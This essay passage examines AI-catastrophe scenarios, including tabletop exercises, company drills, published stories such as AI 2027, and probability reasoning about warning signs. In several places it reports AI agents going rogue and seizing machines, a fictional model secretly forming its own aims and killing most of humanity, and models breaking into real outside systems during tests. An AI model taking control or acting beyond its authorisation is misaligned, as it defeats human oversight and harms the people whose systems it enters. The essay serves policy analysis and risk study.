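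All four groups wanted to be able to shut machines down. The two that worked backwards had to consider installing switches in a huge range of connected products from many different companies, and they raised worries about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would tempt hackers, and the same switch in a private car would give officials a good deal of power over its driver. Some players also asked how a switch would work if the AI had already taken control of the machine, and suggested building it into the hardware.

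The switch seemed obviously desirable in the middle of the crisis, but when players imagined installing it in peacetime, they found costs, opponents and an engineering problem. This is a small result from two groups, but this part of the exercise comes closest to backcasting. In the other runs, players rehearsed a response, which is useful for other reasons but leaves out how the government would get what it needs.

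Even the two groups that worked backwards seem to have stayed close to the moment of crisis. A switch limits the damage once rogue agents are loose. With another half-hour, the groups might have worked further back, to where the agents came from and who could have noticed them before they spread.

### Other scenarios in the series

RAND published its first report on the AI exercises eight days before Robot Insurgency. In *Infinite Potential*, a title the reports share, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the scenario, China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then reports that it has already passed the threshold and asks the government for support.

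The players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedure. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. The players may well have held these opinions before the exercise, but it was still useful because it showed which factual disagreement lay behind the policy disagreement, and analysts can investigate the factual one.

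The scenario also covers the part of Barak's "hot mess" in which one country believes it has a large but temporary lead. The players wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether such a lead would last, but an accurate estimate might also confirm that the lead was real and about to end.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the Viral Uplift exercise, with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to get similar weapons. The players disagreed about whether AI merely strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Even so, they made better biological surveillance and early warning their top priority.

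*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes later exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it, so acting against the company means admitting a mistake and damaging a national asset.

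The second turn is cleverly designed. A rival releases an equally capable model that anyone can download, with few safeguards, and the government loses whatever influence it had through FlowGPT's developer. A plan that depended on that one company's cooperation no longer works, and a minister who has just spent half an hour negotiating with the company will probably remember that.

The European officials had no agreed threshold for when a wave of attacks becomes a national crisis, and spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account. They asked for thresholds settled in advance, technical experts of their own, and rules about what developers must tell governments. One suggestion for getting that information is to use public funding and procurement as leverage.

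The number of runs has grown quickly. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team in October 2025, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and described the aim as preparedness, not prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations. More runs help RAND see which concerns recur, but they provide no evidence of how likely a rogue-agent attack is.

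### Working back from a good ending, with history

In June 2024, the 12 participants in a workshop held by RAND and the Long Run Institute spent most of a day on the backward step. They started from two hopeful visions of 2045. In Rising Choir, an AI tool gathers public opinion and makes direct democracy possible at every level. In The Singularis, people with AI-enhanced bodies and minds live peacefully alongside people without them.

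Lempert and colleagues divided the participants into two groups, one for each vision, and asked them to imagine that they had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how that world came about. After an hour, a professional journalist who covers AI interviewed a spokesperson from each group about the imagined book. The interview format is useful because an interviewer can ask "but why did they agree to that?" more naturally than a facilitator can.

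Over lunch, historians presented three cases from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries: technologies that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied inventions such as electricity, and the power of monopolies. The groups then revised their paths and ended the day by discussing what policymakers should do soon.

The Singularis group produced a believable path in the morning. Patients with chronic diseases demand AI implants, and regulators approve them as treatment. The treatments gradually go beyond restoring health, until they create a new kind of human being without anyone having decided to do so. The group immediately faced the question of who would get the implants and who would decide. The Rising Choir group spent much of the morning disputing whether its world was plausible at all.

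In the afternoon, both groups moved from challenging the assumptions to discussing institutions and policy. The Rising Choir group asked whether twentieth-century institutions would suit a world of new technology, and considered a political or economic shock that could make its utopia much less pleasant.

Lempert and colleagues concluded that history can widen the imagination of people doing backcasting and make their discussion more realistic. This may be right, but people often argue with a premise in the first session and start working with it in the second, so the improvement may not have come from the history. The organisers seem aware of this problem, since they recommend designing future workshops to measure what the history adds. They also advise letting participants create their own scenarios, supplying more detail and data, and inviting a wider range of people. Most of the 12 participants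 already had some connection with RAND or the institute.

An exercise with a catastrophic ending would use different historical cases. Before working back from a panicked ban on AI models, a group could study what governments did after earlier attacks, how long the emergency measures lasted and who ended them. The reading could be shorter than the 30 pages this workshop's participants received, which busy officials are unlikely to finish.

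### Drills at the AI companies

AI companies have begun to hold their own exercises. The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, October 2026) reports that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected something major within six to twelve months.

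An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds preparedness exercises covering a range of scenarios, and said it doesn't treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

The name recalls RAND's format, but the executives seem mainly interested in the public and political revolt that would follow the attack. According to Curi, the planners assume Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would move fast to shut down AI and would run into trouble. Congress might lack the expertise, slowing data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and people could still download open models. The executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster. Much of the effort therefore goes into educating members of Congress.

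The companies are reasoning backward in a sense, since they start from a future crisis and act on it today. In Curi's account, though, their aim is a better position in the political fight, and she describes no step in which they ask how to prevent the attack. They may do that work elsewhere, under another name. A group that ran Barak's "hot mess" scenario this way would prepare to argue against the emergency ban on new models and might never discuss the terrorists.

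The planners' assumptions also shape what they can learn. If they assume that Congress won't understand enough to respond well, they will tend to recommend educating it. Curi quotes a Democratic aide who expects more of Washington and points to cooperation during Covid and the 2008 financial crisis. A second run in which Congress quickly passes a sensible law would be a useful check, though probably less comfortable for some of the companies.

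### What the facilitator has to decide

A facilitator running the hot mess with officials could open the first turn on the day after the terrorist attack, with the president asking for a ban on new AI models by evening. The second turn could jump ahead 18 months, when the ban is still in force, Chinese companies have stopped releasing open models, and an intelligence estimate puts the United States' lead at nine months. The players would then return to the present and decide what to change.

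#### Who plays

People who hold the relevant jobs know what their office can do, what it would refuse to do and whom it would call first. They are also busy, and some will defend their department's current policy out of habit. Giving them somebody else's role can help, but the exercise then loses some of the knowledge they were invited for. RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI and then invited others from agencies that an AI crisis might affect. This seems sensible, because a real crisis would also involve officials who have never thought about AI, such as those from the treasury.

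The exercise should also include people from the companies that own the machines. In Robot Insurgency, the players kept concluding that a shutdown would depend on companies, but the participants came from government, universities and think tanks. An engineer from a power company could have quickly told them what happens when the power is cut. The 1995 exercises included people from industry. For the hot mess scenario, a facilitator would want someone from an AI company, someone who knows Chinese politics well enough to challenge the others' predictions about Beijing, and perhaps a lawyer who can say whether the president has the power to impose the ban.

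#### How much to script

A fixed script gives every group the same events, which is why RAND preferred it to two-sided games. But it also means the players' decisions don't affect what happens next. If a group advises against the ban and the second turn begins with the ban in force, somebody will ask why they bothered. The facilitator can answer that the president overruled them, as happens to real advisers. Another option is to prepare two versions of the second turn, but then only half as many runs are comparable.

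A free game, in which people also play China and the companies, suits an author who is still building a scenario, because it is better at producing moves the author never considered. A fixed script is better for comparing many groups' reactions to a finished scenario.

The facilitator should record which ideas came from the script, in any format. RAND's players discuss courses of action presented by their fictional staffs, and they can easily adopt one they would never have thought of. A simple precaution is to ask players for their own suggestions before showing them any options.

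#### Saving time for the backward step

Two hours is a short time for 13 players. If introductions and two briefings take half an hour, the remaining 90 minutes allow about seven minutes each. Setting aside 30 of those minutes for the backward step gives each player just over two minutes to say how the country could have avoided the disaster. A group that is arguing will readily spend that half-hour on the crisis instead, because it is more exciting.

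A facilitator who wants causes and remedies should therefore book three hours or drop the second turn. A narrow question also helps, because "What should we have done?" tends to produce a call for better coordination. The facilitator can instead ask each player to pick one thing they wanted during the crisis and didn't have, and to write down who would have had to start work on it, by what date, and who would have objected. If the players write before they talk, the facilitator gets an answer from all 13 of them. In an open discussion, the other 12 might just agree with the most senior person.

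The facilitator can then ask the group to choose two of the 13 and defend leaving out the rest. Officials regularly make such choices when they set budgets, and they are likely to be better at this than at predicting a rogue AI's goals.

#### How a failed run looks

Some failures are obvious during the session. Players may spend the first hour arguing about whether the attack could happen, as the Rising Choir group did with its utopia, or the two people who know about AI may lecture the others. A facilitator can limit the first problem by allowing ten minutes for objections, writing them down for the author, and then asking everyone to accept the scenario's facts for the rest of the session. If several groups raise the same objection, the script probably needs revising.

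An exercise can also fail when it seems to have gone well. The discussion is lively, people leave more worried than they arrived, and the notes are full of sensible requests for a task force, a secure telephone line and closer work with industry. But an exercise about an earthquake could have produced the same list. Nobody made a choice that meant giving something up, and the group spent only the last five minutes working backwards, when everyone agreed that there should have been a plan.

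The facilitator may also have steered the group towards its conclusion. If every run of the hot mess scenario ends with a recommendation that the emergency ban expire after a year, and the briefing papers mentioned an expiry date, the recommendation mostly reflects the papers. The organisers could remove the mention of an expiry date and run the exercise again with a new group.

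## Presenting the scenario to readers

An exercise reaches about a dozen people at a time, and if one of them mistakes the script for a forecast, the facilitator can correct them immediately. A writer who publishes a scenario can rarely do this, because most readers read it alone and many people only hear about it secondhand.

### Why tell a story

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought that neither the company nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly. He then wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity. According to CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios."

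The article covers nuclear winter, engineered diseases, an AI that turns the Earth into paper clip factories, and a swarm of AI agents that takes over the internet, mostly without explaining how these would come about. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a cybersecurity researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls such arguments "sci-fi" and thinks AI companies like them because they help with recruiting. It is hard to say whether he is right, because nobody has named a step that would or wouldn't happen. The passage on nuclear war is better because it includes a development readers can watch for. RAND researchers concluded that safeguards in the command systems currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this might change if governments bring AI models into the chain of decisions.

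A story makes its author show how one event leads to the next, whereas an essayist can write that "risks compound" without explaining how. A reader of Barak's outline can see how the American ban leads to alarm in China, and can object to that step.

In a review of *AI 2027* for Inference Magazine, one critic agrees that AI will soon be an excellent programmer but doubts the scenario's next step, in which 200,000 copies of such a programmer make AI research five times faster. He argues that laboratories are short of computing power for experiments, not of people to code them, so he expects a speed-up of somewhere between 20% and threefold, which a laboratory could measure. He probably would not have given a number in response to a general warning about runaway progress.

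Stories also reach people who don't read reports. In *forecasts vs. fiction* (2025), Jasmine Sun says that as a journalist she depends on what people in the field publish, ideally in a form non-technical readers can follow, and that there isn't much of it. Kokotajlo told her that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work, and that Scott Alexander rewrote it several times to make it more engaging.

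Kokotajlo said that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers want to entertain or prove a point rather than represent reality. Backward scenarios are open to the same criticism because their authors choose the ending, often to make a point. Those authors should therefore explain to readers what the story is.

### What "not a prediction" tells a reader

Writers usually present these scenarios with a disclaimer. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a short story called *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), in which a company's model secretly develops aims of its own and eventually kills most of humanity. He tells readers at the start that the story is not a prediction, and that he doesn't expect AI to advance so fast or to be so hard to control. But he also calls it his worst nightmare and says it is disturbingly plausible.

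This is a good disclaimer because it shows readers that the author expects slower progress and more control than in the story, so they know which way to adjust. With only the words "not a prediction", they would have had to guess whether he gave the ending a 1% chance or a 40% chance.

Other authors use similar words but hold quite different beliefs. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of events going exactly as in *AI 2027* is "extremely small", and its authors describe it as one of many possible futures. But it was also their best guess, and he expects broad similarities between the story and what happens. A reader who learns only that each story is "one possible future" could easily assume that Clymer and Kokotajlo are equally confident in their plots.

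A disclaimer at the top of a scenario probably won't stop readers from shifting their beliefs towards its story, though the evidence is indirect. In experiments published in 2000, the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock gave people a story labelled either as fact or as fiction. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed people became, or to how far their beliefs shifted towards the story. However, "fiction" is not quite the same label as "not a prediction", and the stories had nothing to do with AI policy.

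### *AI 2027* and its title

*AI 2027* found readers in high places. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China would carry on regardless. So the scenario had reached one of the most powerful people in the country, but nothing in his answer suggests that it had changed his mind about the race. (The authors had made him the winner of the 2028 election. Kokotajlo told Sun that they weren't confident he would even run.)

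Sun says the scenario went so viral that it became an event in itself, and she separates two arguments about it. One was about the predictions, such as whether AI could speed up its own development so much. The other was about the format, which some critics thought hid how much influence people still have and used the authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The pseudonymous writer titotal found errors in the underlying model and thought the story gave a dangerous illusion of certainty.

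Kokotajlo accepted part of this. He said that some people took the scenario as a statement of what would happen, though most seemed not to. In November 2025, he and his co-authors added a note to prevent that reading by distinguishing the year they thought most likely from their median estimates.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, with the total reaching 50% only in 2031. Then 2027 is the most likely single year, and 2031 is the median, meaning that AGI is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as after it. This person thinks AGI probably won't arrive in 2027, but might still set a scenario in that year because a scenario needs dates. Someone who sees only the title *AI 2027* can't tell whether 2027 is the most likely year or the median.

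The story itself has the same problem. The Inference reviewer points out that Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, gave an 80% range of two weeks to 18 months for one of the abilities an AI would need, and one month to four years for becoming cheap and fast enough. The plot shows a single date for each. The scenario also looked to the reviewer like a "backwards rationalisation" of how AI might take off, although its authors say they wrote it forwards.

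Kokotajlo's preferred remedy is a tree of scenarios written by many people. His team held a contest to encourage others to contribute and received about 15 entries, most of them poor. Most readers saw only the two endings his own team had written.

### The film that Reagan watched

The best-studied disaster story in this area is *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas. The American network ABC broadcast it in November 1983. Estimates of the audience run from just over 80 million to about 100 million.

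People often cite the film as proof that a story can move a president. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), an essay critical of AI disaster scenarios, reports that Ronald Reagan claimed in his diary that the film had helped to change his views on nuclear war, but his entries from autumn 1983 don't support this. In his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, Reagan (1983) wrote that he had watched a tape at Camp David, found it "very effective" and was left "greatly depressed". But he concluded what he already believed, that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war.

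Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote in his diary that the film was "anti-nuke" propaganda, but that the administration would use it to argue that America had to keep doing what it was doing. His secretary of state, George Shultz, was to make that case on ABC straight after the film. In the same entry, Reagan described a "most sobering" briefing on the actual plan for a nuclear attack, and a talk with Shultz about reassuring the Soviets, who seemed to him paranoid about being attacked. If he did become more anxious to avoid a nuclear war that year, the film was one of several possible reasons.

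Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed people nationwide by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before it and some after. The film did not transform views on armaments or nuclear war, or set off a new movement against nuclear weapons. The one surprising change was a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, so his plan to co-opt the film may have worked.

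Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, came to a rather different conclusion. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and asked less about government policy and more about people's own feelings and expectations. After the broadcast, people thought more about nuclear war. They believed they were less likely to survive one and had less desire to. They also felt less able to prevent a war, yet were more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

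The two studies are compatible, because a film can frighten people without changing what they want the government to do. In the second study, though, many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the widely publicised controversy around it, which seems plausible, though other news in those weeks might also have contributed. They measured what people intended to do, but Crossen and colleagues looked at messages to Congress, the White House and antinuclear groups and found no sign of a new campaign.

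The loss of confidence is the most worrying result for someone publishing a scenario about AI, because people who feel that nothing they do will matter are unlikely to support any policy. The film ends in ruins and shows nothing its viewers could have tried. An author can at least mark the points in the story where somebody might have acted.

### A memo from June 2028

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo published by the investment research firm Citrini Research on 22 February 2026, is written as if from June 2028. In it, AI agents replace office workers, companies spend the savings on more AI, and the displaced workers stop spending. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 index of American shares falls by 38%. In the preface, Citrini describes the memo as "a scenario, not a prediction". Citrini tells the story by looking back from an imagined future, but this doesn't show that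 it worked out the scenario backwards.

The next day the Dow Jones index fell by about 1.7%. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) attributed the fall mainly to the memo and partly to uncertainty over tariffs. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

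It was a busy day for bad news. Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026) lists a threat by President Trump to raise global tariffs to 15% and growing tension with Iran. IBM fell 13.1% after Anthropic unveiled new coding tools. The case for the memo's influence is stronger for the payment companies. American Express lost 7.2%, Mastercard 5.8% and Visa 4.5%, and the memo had described AI agents avoiding card fees. Alap Shah, who wrote it with Citrini, was surprised. "I thought there was going to be a small reaction," he said, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*

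Krugman's *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* compares the memo to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion because the memo contained no new facts. The broadcast included occasional notices that it was a drama, but some listeners panicked anyway. Media historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic. Krugman attributes both reactions to existing anxiety, about war and depression in 1938 and about tariffs and Iran in 2026. If he is right, an author can't fully control how readers react to a scenario, because their reaction depends so much on the week it comes out.

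Calling the memo a scenario did little to shape the response. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal in which its strategist Frank Flight mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of employment "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario on Substack, although Citrini had disclaimed that certainty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, calls the memo hypothetical but also writes that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath" in private credit. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, by contrast, notes that Citrini was careful to write "a scenario" and not "a forecast", though it adds that some people might prefer "speculative fiction".

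The memo worked very well as a way to start an argument. Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. He also argued that mass automation would need far more computing power, which would push up its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. He thought the spiral required the owners of AI to spend almost none of their profits, which has never happened.

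Krugman agreed that cheaper services would leave other people with more to spend. He could see AI causing a recession only if the people and companies it hurt were deep in debt, and he saw no evidence of that. But debt is central to the memo, in which well-paid professionals default on their mortgages and software companies default on billions in loans. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much the likely losers owe, which economists can look up.

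Finance experts were less impressed than traders. The Kent Clark Center asked its panel whether an AI-driven productivity boom would substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar employees. With responses weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed and 29% disagreed, some of them strongly. Panellist Anil Kashyap thought Citrini's scenario had large organisations reacting far faster than they plausibly could.

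### Lawson's objection

Lawson has criticised what he calls "cyber-doom" scenarios for years, and he wrote his October 2026 essay in response to reports of the AI companies' disaster drills. He thinks AI companies are repeating an old script from debates about computer security, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. News organisations then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, on the reasoning that if serious people are worried, everyone else should be too.

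Lawson calls such scenarios "official" fiction when governments produce them and "nonofficial" fiction when companies do. He compares the company scenarios to content marketing, in which a firm publishes something that looks like research but also helps sell its products. The intended customer for the company scenarios is Congress. He also says that disaster stories often backfire, "to no one's benefit". He doesn't oppose planning for disasters, and he respects recent efforts to make wargames more systematic.

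His point about evidence is the strongest, and the Citrini memo supports it. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reports that Bloomberg asked the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers about it within days of its publication. Two authors had brainstormed the economic crisis the memo describes, but a reader who first saw the story at that stage would reasonably assume that something had happened.

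Frightening stories can have mixed effects. Viewers of *The Day After* felt more helpless but also said they were more ready to act, and the president they might have been expected to blame became more popular. The film's makers didn't intend that result and might call it a backfire, but it doesn't show that frightening stories generally fail.

The warning about sponsors is fair but easy to overuse. A company that sells AI security may describe a real weakness, and Coxon gave up a job at an AI company to deliver his warning. It is better to ask who gains from the remedy in the story. If an AI company publishes a scenario in which only a well-funded AI company can prevent the catastrophe, readers should look for an independent assessment.

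Defenders of scenarios reply that vague warnings are worse, because nobody can check them. Kokotajlo told Sun that written forecasts also help outsiders tell who understands the subject from who only sounds as if they do. Sun adds that publishing a forecast takes courage, since people who put dates on their predictions know that others will mock them for the ones they get wrong.

This is a good defence of *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate. It is weaker for a backward scenario labelled "not a prediction", because its author can disown every event. For example, Lawson recalls a 1996 RAND exercise in which Iran launches devastating cyberattacks. With America now at war with Iran, he notes, cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. That counts against a forecast, but RAND could reply that it never made one. An author who wants credit for being specific has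 to say which claims they stand behind, such as "governments that hide their best models will frighten their rivals", and what would count against them.

### Labels, confidence levels and second endings

The most important qualification belongs in the title, the opening sentence and any press release, because a preface is the first thing to disappear when somebody posts a screenshot or a journalist writes a summary. The title is better without a year unless the author is prepared to defend that date. "How a ban on AI models could lead to war" is a duller title than "War 2035", but readers won't mistake it for a prediction of when war will happen.

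It should also state what the author believes. For the hot mess, it might read, "I don't expect these particular events, and I think things will more likely than not go well. But I do think several smaller crises could push rival governments into a war neither wants." This is longer than "not a prediction", but it gives readers a claim to argue with, and a journalist who quotes it will get the author's position roughly right. Authors who have money or a job at stake should say so in the same place. For example, an investment firm writing about falling share prices should disclose its holdings.

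Confidence levels are best placed at the few events on which the argument depends, which the author should mark anyway. In the hot mess scenario, the author might be fairly sure that an attack would lead to a ban but only guessing that China would respond with secrecy. A short note in the margin at each point is enough. Giving a confidence level for every event would make the story unreadable and suggest a precision that the author doesn't have. Where dates matter, a range is better than a most likely year, since hardly anyone outside forecasting distinguishes a mode from a median.

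Writing a second ending takes more work than adding a label, but it addresses a problem that a label can't, which is that a single ending can make the future look settled. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare a text that warns of extinction from AI, one that celebrates faster progress, and one concerned with present harms. They argue that each presents the future as more or less settled, which narrows the range of policies people consider. Their evidence is thin, since they read one text from each camp and studied no policymakers. They also write that the group worried about present harms does not regard AI as inevitable. Their concern still applies to a scenario with a single ending, because the author has made every decision lead to the disaster.

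The second ending should split off at a decision somebody could really make. In the hot mess, Congress could let the emergency ban expire after a year, and the story could follow the companies, the security agencies and Beijing from there. The ending needn't be happy. One in which the war is avoided but a terrorist group gets hold of a better model would be more honest than a rescue, and would show officials what they were giving up. If the author has time for only one ending, a list of moments when people could have changed course is a reasonable substitute.

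Before publishing, the author can give the draft to ten people who know nothing about the project and ask them a day later how likely the author thinks this ending is and what, if anything, someone could do about it. If most of them answer "very likely" and "nothing", the author should rewrite the opening, even if the disclaimer looks clear.

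## Why a convincing story is weak evidence

A reader can find every step of a scenario believable and still be wrong to think the whole story likely. A chain of events can never be more probable than any one of its links, and it is usually much less probable. This is the conjunction rule. Barak's route to war has six main links, running from a hostile public to a first strike. Suppose each link has an 80% chance of happening once the ones before it have happened. The chance of the whole chain is then

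0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. If each link has a 60% chance, which is still better than even, the figure drops below 5%. Either way, this is only the chance of war by this route. The chance of war by any route is higher.

Few people do this multiplication in their heads. According to *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration*, a paper on number sense and probability judgements, people often combine separate probabilities into something like a weighted average. For six links at 80% each, that average is 80%, about three times the right answer.

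### What professional forecasters did

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman surveyed 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability of "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the two countries in the same year.

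The forecasters who saw only the suspension gave it an average probability of 0.14%. Those who also saw the invasion gave the pair 0.47%, more than three times as much. (These are geometric means, which a few very high answers distort less.) But every future that contains both events also contains the suspension, so the pair can't be more probable than the suspension alone. The gap was smaller for a question about oil. The forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in prices 0.36%.

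In the forecasters' defence, different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Someone who read about Poland may have remembered a real danger and sensibly raised their estimate. In that case, the people who hadn't thought of Poland made the mistake. The experiment can't show whose estimates were closer to the truth.

That defence doesn't work for another of Tversky and Kahneman's questions, in which the same students judged both possibilities. They estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had a heart attack. Of 147 students, 65% gave the higher figure to the narrower group. Misreading the second question as asking how common heart attacks are among men over 55 is at best part of the explanation, because other students who were asked exactly that gave an average answer of 59%, compared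 with 45% among those who had made the error. *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* says psychologists still have no generally accepted explanation of the effect.

Motives are especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman described a secretive importer under police investigation and asked students to rank the possible findings by likelihood. On average, the students ranked "Mr. P. killed one of his employees" as less likely than the same killing committed to stop the employee from talking to the police.

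A scenario author who writes the story forward has to give Beijing a reason to stop Chinese companies from releasing open models, and a good reason makes the story more believable. But Beijing could also stop them for some other reason, so a story that specifies one reason is less probable than the same story without it. The author should still include the reason so that critics have something to examine, but readers shouldn't treat their growing conviction as a sign that the events are becoming more likely.

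Students made the error less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, the share of students making the error fell to 25%. It fell to 11% when they also asked students to say first how many of the men were over 55.

### Reading the chain in the wrong direction

Readers of a backward scenario can also confuse two probabilities. The scenario starts from the disaster, so it addresses how likely the path is given the disaster. A policymaker who sees one of the steps happen wants to know how likely the disaster is given the path, and that probability can be very different.

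Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures end badly. A warning sign appears in 60 of those 100, so an author working back from the disaster would be right to feature it prominently. But the sign also appears in 400 of the 900 futures that don't end badly.

| | Sign appears | Sign doesn't appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures that end badly | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Other futures | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| All futures | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

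Somebody who sees the sign is in one of 460 futures, and 60 of them, or 13%, end badly. The chance was 10% before they saw it, so a sign that appears on most paths to disaster has raised the chance of disaster by only three percentage points.

In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(disaster given sign) = P(sign given disaster) × P(disaster) ÷ P(sign) = 0.60 × 0.10 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.13

The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how much more common it is in futures that end in disaster than in the others. Here it appears in 60% of the bad futures and 44% of the others, a small difference. If it appeared in only 40 of the other 900 futures, seeing it would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 60%. Even a step that the disaster can't happen without may be a poor sign. If such a step appears in all 100 bad futures and in 800 of the others, seeing it raises the chance from 10% to only about 11%.

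Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible futures end in catastrophe. Someone who writes a scenario backwards has usually spent months on those 100 and hardly any time on the other 900. That is a sensible way to look for causes, but judging a warning sign also requires knowing how often it appears in futures without a catastrophe.

Barak's guess that disaster would take the form of a hot mess is "conditioned on AGI turning out badly". A reader who remembers only that he expects a hot mess could mistake this for a prediction that disaster will happen. If he gave a bad outcome a 10% chance and thought 60% of bad outcomes would be hot messes, the chance of a disastrous hot mess would be 6%, and the chance of the particular war in his outline would be a small part of that.

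### Events in 2026 that looked familiar

Two developments in 2026 resembled middle steps in Barak's chain. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

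Barak's outline includes restricted models and AIs acting in the outside world without authority. Both developments could also happen in a future that turns out well, even though someone who had read the outline could easily have felt that the story was coming true. A government that handles AI sensibly might hold back a model for a few weeks while experts examine it. Companies will test their models' hacking abilities as those abilities grow, and some of the tests will be badly set up.

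Suppose the numbers in the table describe government limits on releases. Seeing the limits raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 13%. Suppose break-ins during tests are just as informative and occur independently of the limits. Then 36 of the bad futures and about 178 of the others contain both, and the chance of disaster is about 17%. The real increase would probably be smaller, because a break-in gives a government a reason to restrict models, so the two are more likely to occur together even in futures without a disaster.

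All of these numbers, including the 10%, are made up for illustration. The exercise is meant to reveal what people disagree about. A more worried person might say that models break into real companies in only 100 of the 900 futures that go well. Seeing a break-in would then raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 37.5%. To defend the figure of 100, they would have to explain why companies that handle AI well would rarely make such a mistake. It is better to argue about that than about whether the story "feels right".

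The match is also inexact. In Barak's outline, the government restricts every new model after a terrorist attack, and the restriction becomes the new normal. The June withdrawal covered two models and lasted less than three weeks. It also happened before Barak published his essay in July, so it can't count as a successful prediction. A fair tally also includes the steps that haven't happened. Chinese developers were still releasing the strongest open models in late 2026, although in the outline they have stopped. In the table, the absence of a sign lowers the chance of disaster from 10% to about 7%, but people rarely notice such absences.

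### What imagining does to a probability

Even a reader who gets the arithmetic right must estimate how likely each step is, and imagining a step can change that estimate. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Although they had learned nothing new about either candidate, the students who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning.

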